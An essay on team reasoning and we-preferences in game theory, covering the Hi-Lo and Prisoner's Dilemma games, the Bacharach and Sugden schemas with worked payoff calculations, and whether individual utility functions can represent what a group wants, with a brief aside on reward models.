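# Team reasoning and we-preferences: can models of individual utility represent what people want as a group?

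## What changes when people ask "what should we do?"

Team reasoning is a way of deciding in which a person works out which combination of actions would be best for a group she belongs to, and then does her part in it. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s, though philosophers such as David Hodgson and Donald Regan had proposed versions of the idea earlier. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", the question each person asks in standard decision theory, and she acts on a we-preference. A we-preference is a ranking of options that a person holds or acts on as a member of a group, from the group's point of view. Other philosophers explain related cases differently. Margaret Gilbert starts from commitments that people make together, and Raimo Tuomela from a distinct way of thinking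 as a group member. Economists usually describe what a person wants with an individual utility function, and much of the argument about we-preferences concerns whether such a function can capture them.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

An agent prefers one option to another if she takes it to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. A utility function assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers. If Ann likes the train better than the bus and the bus better than walking, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 900, 12 and −5, because only the order counts. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when an agent's ranking meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. She must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least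 as good as B, she must find C at least as good as A (transitivity).

A ranking of options is not enough for someone who has to weigh chances. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use choices between lotteries to give options numbers with meaningful gaps between them. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares which she gets. If that chance is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

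Their theorem shows that this procedure works when her preferences over lotteries meet four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if she ranks one option between two others, she finds some lottery over those two exactly as good as it. Independence requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when the same chance of a third option is mixed into both. Her preferences meet all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their chances. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

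The theorem does not require anyone to calculate utilities consciously, nor does it make one person's utilities comparable with another's. Two people can rank the three cities identically, and even be indifferent at the same lottery odds, although one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Adding Ann's utility to Ben's to compute what is best for the two of them therefore takes a further assumption.

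The theorem also makes no assumption about what kind of thing the agent is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many economists want the notion of utility to cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person. If the joint ranking of a married couple or a ship's crew met the axioms, a utility function could represent it, just as one can represent a person's ranking. The hard question is whether separate utility functions for each member can also represent what the group wants.

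### Hi-Lo

In game theory, a game is a situation in which what is best for one player depends on what the others do. An action profile is a list of actions, one for each player. A player's payoff is the number her utility function assigns to a profile's outcome. A Nash equilibrium is an action profile in which no player can gain by changing only her own action.

In a Hi-Lo game two people each choose High or Low. Matching on High pays both more than matching on Low, and a mismatch pays nothing. Ann and Ben might have lost each other in a railway station with no working phone. Each can wait in the warm café (High) or on the cold platform (Low), and either place is fine so long as the other turns up. The version in Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, has these payoffs, Ann's first:

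| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Obviously they should both choose High, and in experiments nearly everyone does, but it is hard to say why. In game theory, Ann should make the best reply to what she expects Ben to do. If she expects him to choose High, she should choose High, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If she expects him to choose Low, she should choose Low, which gives her 1 instead of 0. Both (High, High) and (Low, Low) are Nash equilibria. If she is unsure and thinks Ben will choose High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better whenever *p* is above one third.

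That threshold is low, which may be why the problem looks trivial. But Ann still needs a reason to put *p* above one third, and she can only find it in Ben's own reasoning. Ben, likewise, should choose High if he has reason to expect Ann to, but she has given him none yet. Even if both are perfectly rational and this is common knowledge (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on), it does not follow that either will choose High. A shared expectation of High would confirm itself, as Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency*, but so would a shared expectation of Low.

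Both players can see that (High, High) is better for both, as people who meet this argument for the first time tend to point out. But (High, High) is a profile of actions, and neither player can choose a profile, because Ann picks only the row and Ben picks only the column.

A more technical reply is that Ann, not knowing what Ben will choose, should treat High and Low as equally likely. High is then worth 1 on average and Low one half, so she chooses High. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show that if this argument were sound, Ben could follow it too, foresee that Ann will choose High, and choose High for certain, which contradicts the even odds she began with. The calculation is a fine rule of thumb for dealing with a partner who may be choosing at random, but it doesn't show that two rational players would choose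 High. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

Theories that predict High are easy to find if we drop the assumption of perfect rationality. But Gold and Sugden reasonably find it odd to need a theory of human error to explain success at such a simple task.

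When Ann asks what *we* should do, she compares the four profiles, sees that (High, High) is the best, and chooses High because that is her part in it. She no longer derives her choice from a prediction of Ben's. This reasoning requires group identification, which means that she thinks of the two of them as a single agent with one objective. In the simplest version of the theory, it must also be common knowledge that Ben does the same. The puzzle about expectations therefore partly remains, because Ann still relies on an assumption about how Ben sees the situation. But she can work out what to do from that assumption without circular reasoning.

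### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In Hi-Lo the question "what should I do?" has no settled answer, and "what should we do?" supplies one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both questions can have answers, and they conflict. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers. If neither confesses, each serves two years for a lesser crime. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Staying silent is the cooperative choice here, towards the partner at any rate, and confessing is defection. Gold's version of the game uses these numbers:

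| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets one more by defecting, whatever Ben does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same holds for Ben. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves each with 1, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. An unenforced promise to cooperate does not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

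If Ann and Ben ask "what should we do?", they can first rule out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both. This doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. Ruling out the two profiles in which only one of them cooperates takes a further argument. Adding up the payoffs gives 6 for mutual cooperation and 4 for either of those profiles, but it assumes that the two utility scales are comparable. Gold and Sugden therefore say only that (cooperate, cooperate) is at least a credible answer.

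Ann can thus reason correctly to both "the best action for me is to defect" and "the best pair of actions for us is not the one in which we both defect". Gold and Sugden trace the clash to the premises. The agent is Ann in one argument and the pair in the other, and she cannot reason as both at once. This explains how both arguments can be valid, but not which agent she should reason as. Many game theorists still insist that anyone who cooperates in a true Prisoner's Dilemma has made a mistake. Hardly anyone would say so about choosing High, so Hi-Lo is clearer evidence that best-reply reasoning is incomplete.

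### Why caring about others is not enough

Game theory can already represent Ann caring about Ben, which is all that "we" may seem to mean. Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, and players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on game theory gives the example of two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta, the other those of Bogotá. An aid agency gives the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and the least if each names her own. The saints are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better for her own cause by naming her own city, but when both do so, both causes receive less than if each had named the other's.

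We can include concern for the other player directly in a player's utility. Let Ann's utility be λ times her own payoff plus (1 − λ) times Ben's, so that λ = 1 makes her an egoist and λ = 0 a complete altruist. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are the same in every cell, so the weighted sum is still 2, 1 or 0 whatever λ is. Gold and Colman therefore conclude that altruism does not solve the problem. An altruistic Ann wants Ben to have company in the warm café, but each still has to work out where the other will go.

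In the Prisoner's Dilemma, altruism can be enough for cooperation, depending on the payoffs. With equal weights, the payoffs in the table above become 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a mismatch and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, so ordinary best-reply reasoning leads to cooperation. If mutual defection instead gives each player 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but equal weights now give 3, 1.5 and 2. The altruists are then in a Hi-Lo game, with two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. Equal weights have this effect only when two defectors together get more than a defector and a cooperator together. Gold and Colman write as if it always happened, though the payoffs they use themselves don't meet this condition.

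A payoff transformation adds other motives to the payoffs, but each person still reasons as an individual. Team reasoning also involves an agency transformation, which changes the agent the reasoning is about. An altruist's generous preferences are still her own, and she asks what she alone should do about them. A we-preference ranks what the group might do together.

### Three things "representing" a preference can mean

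Whether an individual utility function can represent a we-preference depends on what we require of a representation. The least demanding requirement is that the function reproduce the choices a person makes in one situation, which is easy to meet. Ann went to the café, so a function that assigns 1 to High and 0 to Low reproduces her choice. Many theorists have taken a similarly modest view since the economist Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, using "utility" to mean whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, with no claim about her mind.

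The game theorist Ken Binmore makes a related argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann and Ben cooperate because they care about the team, he holds, the modeller wrote down the wrong payoffs. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium if its payoff is raised far enough. This is a fair point about modelling, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the corrected payoffs are consistent with cooperation but don't single it out.

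Predicting choices in new situations is harder. Economists routinely estimate a utility function from some choices and use it to forecast others. If Ben sends word that he is already on the platform, the function that gives High a 1 and Low a 0 wrongly predicts that Ann will stay in the café. A function over outcomes, with 2 for meeting in the café, 1 for meeting on the platform and 0 for missing each other, correctly predicts that she will go to the platform. When Ben has sent no word, however, this function gives no prediction until the modeller adds Ann's belief about what Ben will do. Any probability above one third that he will choose High yields her choice of High, but the utility function doesn't determine whether the same probability will hold with another partner or with other payoffs.

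The most demanding task is to state what the person is trying to achieve, and here it matters what one takes preferences to be. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, contrast the view that preferences are constructs for redescribing behaviour with the view that they are real mental states. According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists hold something like the second view, treating a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. On that view, one act of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can have different explanations. Ann may have wanted Ben to do well, or she may have wanted the two of them to do well and seen cooperating as her share of it. In Hi-Lo we cannot distinguish these motives from the payoffs, even in principle, because 2, 1 and 0 are Ann's payoffs, Ben's payoffs and the natural payoffs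 for the pair. For this reason, Gold and Sugden define a payoff function as representing what some specific agent wants to achieve, which means the agent has to be named along with the numbers.

AI developers face the same problem when they fit a reward model, which assigns scores, to people's recorded preferences and train a system to score highly. A reward model that reproduces the choices people made can still mispredict what they would choose in other situations, or represent what they wanted as a group as what each wanted individually.

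## How does team reasoning work, step by step?

### Utilitarian beginnings

The question "what should we do?" came into decision theory from a dispute among utilitarians. An act utilitarian chooses whichever of her own acts will do the most good. A rule utilitarian follows the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them. Hodgson argued in 1967 that rule utilitarianism does not reduce to act utilitarianism, and Gold and Sugden credit his argument with the first use of the Hi-Lo game. Suppose Ann and Ben, who have lost each other in the station, are both act utilitarians, and the payoffs measure the total good. If Ben is heading for the cold platform, Ann does the most good by going there too, and the same holds for Ben if Ann is heading there. Both can follow act utilitarianism perfectly and still end up on the cold platform. If Ann is a rule utilitarian, she goes to the café,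 but that does no good if Ben is on the platform.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, looked for a theory that would avoid both failures. He called a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results open to them as a group, given what everyone else does. Act utilitarianism is not adaptable, because Ann and Ben can both satisfy it on the platform without producing the best result. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a short account of the book, points out that rule utilitarianism fails the test when only one person follows it. Regan also proved that no theory is adaptable if it prescribes only outward acts, such as pushing or not pushing, which we can describe without mentioning the agent's motive.

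Regan's own theory therefore includes a procedure in which each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and then does her part in the best plan for that group, given what outsiders will do. Regan found something close to this in a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod, which Jonathan Harrison had dismissed as either circular or self-contradictory. Harrison's objection is understandable because Ann has to find out whether Ben is willing to cooperate with those who are willing, and his answer may depend on what he finds out about her. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the idea is logically sound, and Sugden later had to address the same worry.

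Regan was writing about what morality requires, so his group could include everyone and its goal was the overall good. Sugden and Bacharach made team reasoning part of decision theory, and both thought that people actually reason this way. Their teams can be as small as two people in a station, with a goal that matters to nobody else.

### The basic schema

Gold and Sugden write each version of the theory as a schema, a list of premises followed by a conclusion about what to do. They count a schema as valid if, over a broad class of games, the choices it yields tend to succeed by the standard set in its premises. In a familiar kind of individual reasoning, I must go left or right, left leads to one outcome and right to another, and I want the first outcome more, so I should go left. If we replace "I" with "we" and the two actions with the four possible pairs of actions, the same form of reasoning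 concludes that *we* should choose the best pair.

But neither Ann nor Ben can carry out a pair of actions, so the reasoning has to end with something one person can do. In *simple team reasoning*, S is the group, U is a team payoff function that gives higher numbers to outcomes the group wants more, and A is an action profile. Ann reasons as follows:

1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge among us.
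3. Everyone in S wants U to be as high as possible, which is also common knowledge.
4. A gives a higher U than any other profile, and we all know this in the same way.

*So I should do my part of A.*

The schema yields no conclusion unless every member of S identifies with S, meaning that they think of it as a single agent. It also yields no conclusion if two profiles tie for best, as they would if the station had two equally warm cafés. Gold and Sugden leave such ties aside. If Ann is the only member of S, the schema reduces to ordinary individual reasoning, so they treat individual reasoning as a special case of team reasoning.

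Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that anyone who accepts the individual reasoning about left and right but rejects its group counterpart must think that group agency makes no sense. In the schema, each "we" premise has a counterpart that a single person can hold. Ann does all the reasoning in her own head, and the group appears only in what she is thinking about. This answers a possible objection that "we want" is mysterious because wanting and choosing happen in individual minds. Gold and Sugden take no position on whether groups are real agents, since two strangers pushing a car can reason as a team without forming a collective mind.

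Team reasoning depends heavily on the step from "we should do A" to "I should do my part". Bacharach, quoted in Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014), treats this step as a matter of logic. If I am convinced that we should pass each other on the left, he argues, I must also think that I should pass you on the left. The inference looks less secure when the other person might not cooperate. If Ben is about to step to his right, and Ann steps to her left because that is her part of the best plan, they will collide. Gold grants that people dispute Bacharach's logic, but argues that standard decision theory has a similar difficulty. Someone who makes a plan on Monday relies on her Friday self to carry it out, and explaining why her Friday self should do so is no easier than explaining why a team member should do her part.

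In simple team reasoning, at least, Ann need not worry about a collision. The schema applies to her only when it also applies to Ben, so she can work out that he will reach the matching conclusion if he is rational. Team reasoning avoids the circularity in Hi-Lo in this way.

### When some members do not take part

Common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group is a strong assumption. Suppose four friends are in a car that breaks down in the snow, and one refuses to get out and push. The other three can still ask what they should do, and work out the best plan for three people while the fourth stays in the car. They may still want all four to get home.

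Bacharach called this *restricted team reasoning*. Gold and Sugden write T for the team, the members of S who do identify with S. The premises become:

1. I belong to T.
2. Everyone in T identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in T.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible, which is also common knowledge in T.
4. One combination of actions by T's members gives the highest U, given what the other members of S will do, and T's members have common knowledge of this too.

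*So I should do my part of that combination.*

In the snow example, T is the three friends who help, and S is those three plus the passenger who refuses. U measures what is good for S, so the team still counts the passenger's interests. Regan's theory has the same structure, with the cooperative utilitarians as T and everyone in the world as S.

The members of T identify with S rather than with each other because, for Bacharach, identification is a person's response to a situation and comes before any team exists. If forming the team were something the team did, an earlier team would have to do it, and so on without end.

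Restricted team reasoning also requires knowing what the non-members will do. We can predict that an individual reasoner will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but we cannot predict what one will choose in Hi-Lo, so Ann cannot plan around Ben's choice until she learns it some other way.

### Bacharach: seeing the problem as "ours"

In *Beyond Individual Choice*, Bacharach (2006) proposed revising game theory to explain how people coordinate and why they sometimes cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas. In his theory, whether Ann team reasons depends on her frame, the set of concepts with which she sees the decision. She can reason only with those concepts, so if "we" is not among them, she won't consider which profile is best for the team.

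Ann's frame comes from a psychological process, not a choice. Bacharach described this process, affiliation, as one in which someone who already has a certain group in mind comes to think of it as "us". He proposed that a game can prompt affiliation if it has *strong interdependence*, which roughly means that it has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other possible profile. Hi-Lo has this property because of (Low, Low), and the Prisoner's Dilemma because of mutual defection. Someone who notices that she and the other player could do better together is more likely to think of the two of them as a unit.

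The Prisoner's Dilemma can prevent this, because Ann may also notice that Ben could double-cross her by defecting while she cooperates. She sees a common interest when she compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, but when she looks at the outcomes in which only one of them cooperates, she sees that each can gain at the other's expense. Bacharach compared this to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. He expected the "we" frame to come to mind more reliably in Hi-Lo, where nobody can gain by abandoning the best profile.

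Gold breaks the route from frame to action into steps and illustrates them with a shopper buying an orange. In the 1980s many shoppers cared whether their oranges came from South Africa. For the origin to affect a purchase, a shopper had to notice it, see it as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. Likewise, Ann has to notice that she and Ben could act together, identify with the pair, and then team reason. Bacharach attributes the move from one step to the next to psychological processes, while Sugden attributes it to decisions.

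In most of his book, Bacharach assumed that anyone who identifies with a group goes on to team reason, though a footnote allows that some may not. If four people in five identified with the group and three quarters of those went on to team reason, the probability that a person team reasons would be 0.6.

Although people cannot choose their own frames in this theory, they can influence each other's. Bacharach's notes for an unwritten chapter give the example of one person asking another, "Would you like to dance?" The question may lead both to see dancing as something they could do together. Gilbert would treat the same words as a first step towards a commitment.

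Bacharach thus needed a form of reasoning for someone who sees the problem as "ours" but doesn't know whether the other person does. In *circumspect team reasoning* each member of S identifies with S with some probability *w*, independently of the others. A protocol is a plan that lists an action for every member of S, but only those who turn out to be in T will follow it. The premises are:

1. I belong to T.
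2. Everyone in T identifies with S.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible.
4. One protocol gives the highest expected U, allowing for what people outside T will do.

*So I should do my part of that protocol.*

Ordinary common knowledge of these premises is impossible, because Ann doesn't know who is in T. Gold and Sugden instead require each of the last three to be common knowledge conditional on membership, meaning that anyone in T knows it, knows that anyone else in T knows it, and so on. They compare this to a secret political organisation whose members know only a few of their comrades but know that every member has sworn the same oath.

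The members also have to know *w*. Bacharach suggests that when Ann sees a situation as a problem for "us", she also gets a sense of how likely Ben is to see it the same way. This is a guess about psychology, and it is convenient for the theory because without it two team reasoners might estimate *w* differently and settle on different protocols.

### A worked example

Gold and Sugden use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. Here, the team payoff is the average of the payoffs to the two players, Ann and Ben, which assumes that their utilities are comparable. A team need not aim for the highest average, but using the average keeps the arithmetic simple.

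| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 8, 8 (average 8) | 0, 10 (average 5) |
| **Ann: defect** | 10, 0 (average 5) | 6, 6 (average 6) |

If Ann and Ben have common knowledge that both identify with the pair, simple team reasoning is enough for each to conclude that they should cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives the highest average payoff. If each wanted the highest average payoff but still asked "what should I do?", they would still face a version of Hi-Lo, like the altruists described earlier.

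Now suppose that each of them sees the problem as "ours" with probability *w*, and otherwise reasons as an individual and defects. Consider the protocol "cooperate if you see the problem as ours". There are three possibilities:

- Both see it as "ours", with probability *w*². Both cooperate, and the team payoff is 8.
- Exactly one does, with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*). The team payoff is 5.
- Neither does, with probability (1 − *w*)². Both defect, and the team payoff is 6.

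The expected team payoff is therefore

8*w*² + 5 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 6(1 − *w*)² = 4*w*² − 2*w* + 6.

If both players defect no matter how they see the problem, the team payoff is certain to be 6. The cooperative protocol does better only when 4*w*² − 2*w* is above zero, which requires *w* to be above one half.

| *w* | "Cooperate if you see it as ours" | "Always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 6 |
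| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6.75 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |

At *w* = 0.25 the cooperative protocol does worst, because it often produces a lone cooperator and rarely a cooperating pair. If Ann cooperates when she sees the problem as "ours" and Ben always defects, or the reverse, the expected team payoff is 6 − *w*. This is always below 6, so the choice is between the two protocols in the table.

The threshold rises as cooperating alone gets worse. If the lone cooperator gets −4 instead of 0, a mixed outcome averages 3, and *w* has to be above three quarters. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and individual reasoning still leads to defection.

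Even when the cooperative protocol is clearly best for the team, Ann's self-interest still favours defecting, as it does in any Prisoner's Dilemma. At *w* = 0.9, the protocol has an expected team payoff of 7.44. Ann's own expected payoff is 7.2 if she cooperates and 9.6 if she defects while Ben follows the protocol.

Bacharach offered this model as an explanation of why some people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and others defect. In this game, however, the model predicts that nobody cooperates if *w* is below one half, not even those who see the problem as "ours", and that more than half of the players cooperate if *w* is above one half. Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play such games for money. These payoffs could not produce a rate in that range if the players knew the true value of *w*. The rate could come from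 payoffs with a lower threshold for *w*, or from players who overestimate how many others think as they do.

The calculation also includes cases in which Ann does not see the problem as "ours", although she must see it that way to be making the calculation. Suppose *w* is 0.4 and consider a hundred pairs. On average, both players cooperate in 16 pairs, one does in 48, and neither does in 36. The average team payoff is 5.84, which is worse than the 6 from universal defection. But Ann knows that she is one of the 80 people who see the problem as "ours". Of those 80, 32 are in pairs that get 8 and 48 are in pairs that get 5, so their average is 6.2, which is better than 6. The results differ because each pair in which both cooperate contains two team reasoners, and so counts twice when we average over these 80 people instead of over pairs. If we calculate the expected payoff for Ann's pair given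 that she sees the problem as "ours", the threshold for *w* falls to one third.

The formula with a threshold of one half evaluates the protocol before anyone knows who will follow it. That seems closer to the spirit of the theory, since the protocol is supposed to be the group's plan, not Ann's. But when *w* is between one third and one half, a person who asks which plan is best for "us" gets different answers depending on whether she takes into account that she is asking.

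### Sugden: assurance and endorsement

At *w* = 0.9 Bacharach's Ann cooperates, and one time in ten she gets nothing while Ben gets 10. Sugden objects to a theory that exposes her to this risk. He thinks people team reason to cooperate for mutual benefit, and each does her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs.

Sugden treats team reasoning as a consistent set of rules for drawing conclusions, but he doesn't claim that it is rational. Ann might endorse these rules and Ben might not, without either being irrational. So Ann needs some ground other than common knowledge of rationality for expecting Ben to reason as she does.

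Sugden calls this ground *reason to believe*. Ann has reason to believe something if it follows from propositions she accepts, by rules of inference she accepts. For team reasoning, Ann needs reason to believe that Ben is a team reasoner, reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she is one, and so on. Gold and Sugden call this *reciprocal* reason to believe. It does not include reason for Ann to believe that she herself will cooperate, since she is still deciding whether to do so.

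*Mutually assured team reasoning* then has these premises:

1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S, and I acknowledge U as its objective.
3. We have reciprocal reason to believe that the members of S all identify with S and acknowledge U as its objective.
4. We have reciprocal reason to believe that the members of S all endorse this very form of reasoning and act on it.
5. We have common reason to believe that A gives a higher U than any other profile.

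*So I should do my part of A.*

The word "acknowledge" replaces "want" because Bacharach and Sugden describe Ann's relation to the group's goal differently. In Bacharach's theory, Ann takes on the goal when she identifies with the group, and pursues it even if others don't. In Sugden's, she is ready to do her part in a joint effort towards the goal, but need not want to pursue it alone. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014), a later version of his theory, replaces the team's utility function with its members' common interests and lets them coordinate by following existing practices.

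The premise about endorsement refers to the schema that contains it, which brings back Harrison's charge of circularity. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of a treaty that comes into force once a certain number of countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is committed from that moment, but it doesn't have to do anything yet. None of the countries is waiting for the others to act before it decides. In the same way, Ann can endorse mutually assured team reasoning on her own, but her endorsement leads to action only when she is assured that the others have endorsed it too.

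The treaty shows that the idea is coherent, but Ann cannot look up what Ben has endorsed the way governments can look up which countries have ratified, so she needs other evidence. Gold and Sugden suggest public acts of commitment, or long experience of how people behave. If strangers in a town generally give directions when someone asks, each resident may take this as evidence that the others reason as a team. Even with such evidence, Ann still has to decide whether to endorse team reasoning herself, since, as Gold notes, a person can have assurance without endorsing it. A person can also endorse it without having assurance. In Sugden's theory, assurance also matters earlier, because Ann cannot see herself as a member of a team without some confidence that the others see themselves as members.

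Experience explains less about Hi-Lo than about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ben has gone to the café every time he and Ann have lost each other, Ann has reason to expect him there and can choose the café by ordinary best-reply reasoning, without team reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a record of cooperation gives an individual reasoner no reason to cooperate, so endorsement makes the difference. Endorsement can also matter in Hi-Lo if Ann and Ben face a version they have never met before. Ann cannot predict Ben's choice directly from his past choices in other games, but if those choices are evidence that he reasons as a team member, she can work out what he will do.

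It is less clear how much assurance is enough. On Gold's reading, Sugden's team members must be sure that everyone will cooperate, and they do not maximise expected utility under uncertainty. But evidence from past behaviour rarely makes anyone certain, and the schema has no counterpart of *w* to mark when Ann may rely on that evidence. Bacharach's theory gives a definite threshold, but it assumes that team reasoners know *w*.

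### When Ann knows that Ben is not a team reasoner

Suppose Ann identifies with the pair but knows that Ben doesn't, and that he will therefore defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the theories lead to the same action. Under restricted team reasoning, the team payoff is 5 if Ann cooperates and 6 if she defects, so she should defect. Mutually assured team reasoning yields no conclusion, because Ann has no assurance that Ben identifies with the pair. She presumably falls back on individual reasoning and defects as well.

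The theories diverge when the team does better with one cooperator than with none. This happens in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, if we again average the players' payoffs. A lone cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4, an average of 2, while mutual defection averages 1.

| What Ann should do if Ben will defect | Payoffs 10, 8, 6, 0 | Payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
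| Simple team reasoning | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Restricted team reasoning | Defect (6 against 5) | Cooperate (2 against 1) |
| Mutually assured team reasoning | No conclusion | No conclusion |

Under restricted team reasoning, Ann should cooperate in the second game even though she knows that Ben is free riding. She loses 1 and he gains 3, which counts as a gain because she is pursuing the good of the pair. Circumspect team reasoning gives the same result when Ann isn't certain about Ben. With these payoffs, the cooperative protocol is worth 1 + 2*w*, which is above 1 however small *w* is, so there is no longer a threshold.

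Sugden would reject this result because Ann has no assurance that Ben will do his part, and because she ends up worse off than if she had never thought of herself as a team member. Bacharach left open how a team would rank the mixed outcomes, so he is not committed to Ann's sacrifice in this game, but he did not rule out such sacrifices in general. He thought that group identification could explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for their cause. Gold says that in such cases the team is smaller than the group whose interests it promotes.

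We might not be able to decide between the two theories by telling people that their partner will defect and seeing whether they still cooperate. If they did so in a game like the second one, Sugden's theory could not easily explain it as team reasoning. But if they stopped, both theories could explain it. On Bacharach's theory, the news that Ben will defect draws Ann's attention to the double-cross, and that may stop her from seeing the problem as "ours".

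## What does a team want, and does it follow from what its members want?

Team reasoners try to maximize the team's payoff, but the schemas for team reasoning don't specify what that payoff is. This hardly matters in Hi-Lo, because any plausible team payoff function would rank the warm café above the cold platform. When members want different things, Ann has to know whether and how the group's wants depend on theirs.

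### The pub and the wine bar

Sugden's *Team Preferences* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2000) defines a team preference as the ranking a team acts on. Formally, this generalises individual preference, because the agent whose choices a ranking guides may be one person or several acting together. The definition does not refer to what the members prefer when they choose for themselves.

In Sugden's example, every member of a group prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars. He sees nothing inconsistent in this. We might imagine old friends who have always met in pubs and think of themselves as a pub crowd. When one of them plans an evening, she asks where *we* go, and so she chooses a pub.

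The friends could know each other's tastes and still go to the pub, so the example doesn't depend on a mistake. In real life, though, the usual explanation may well be that each person wrongly believes the others like pubs, and they would all be relieved if someone spoke up. If "prefer" means whatever leads a person to act, then each friend must prefer the pub, at least when she is with the others, and the example is ruled out by definition. In his later work, Sugden avoids this by using payoffs to measure each person's interests as she judges them, leaving open whether she acts on them.

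Suppose that a second group of friends has the same individual utilities as the first, but goes to wine bars. Any rule that computes a group's ranking from its members' utilities must give both groups the same ranking, so it will be wrong about one of them. A utility function can represent each group's ranking, with 1 for the pub and 0 for the wine bar for the first group, and the reverse for the second. But we can't work out either function from the members' utilities alone, so we would have to find out separately what each group wants. Gilbert also thinks that a group's preference can differ from those of its members, though she explains this by joint commitment.

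### The Pareto condition and the average

Bacharach thought it reasonable to assume that a team's payoff rises with its members' payoffs. On this assumption, if one profile is better than another for at least one member and worse for none, the team must prefer it. This is the Pareto condition, and it rules out the pub example if the members' payoffs reflect only their taste in bars. Bacharach also suggested that a team might add up its members' payoffs, or follow principles of fairness such as those in John Nash's theory of bargaining, but he did not settle on a formula.

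The Pareto condition is enough to select High in Hi-Lo, but it leaves much more open when interests conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed to spend an evening together but forgot to settle where, and they can't reach each other. Each can go to the opera, a restaurant or the pub. If they go to different places, both get 0. If they meet, their payoffs are:

| Both go to | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
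| Opera | 12 | 0 |
| Restaurant | 6 | 3 |
| Pub | 4 | 6 |

Ben dislikes opera so much that he would be just as happy to miss Ann as to meet her there. If we leave out random choices, such as tossing a coin, the Pareto condition rules out only the outcome in which they miss each other. The three meetings are all Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for Ann or Ben without being worse for the other.

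If the team wants the highest average payoff, Ann and Ben should go to the opera, where the average is 6, compared with 5 at the pub and 4.5 at the restaurant. Ben would then be doing his part for the team but receiving no payoff himself.

Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, object both to this kind of sacrifice and to the comparison of utilities behind it. Multiplying Ben's payoffs by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but gives the pub by far the highest average. Expected utility theory doesn't fix the scale of Ben's utilities, yet that scale determines where the team goes. A similar problem arises in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2. If one player would get 5 by defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0, the average is higher for that outcome than for mutual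 cooperation.

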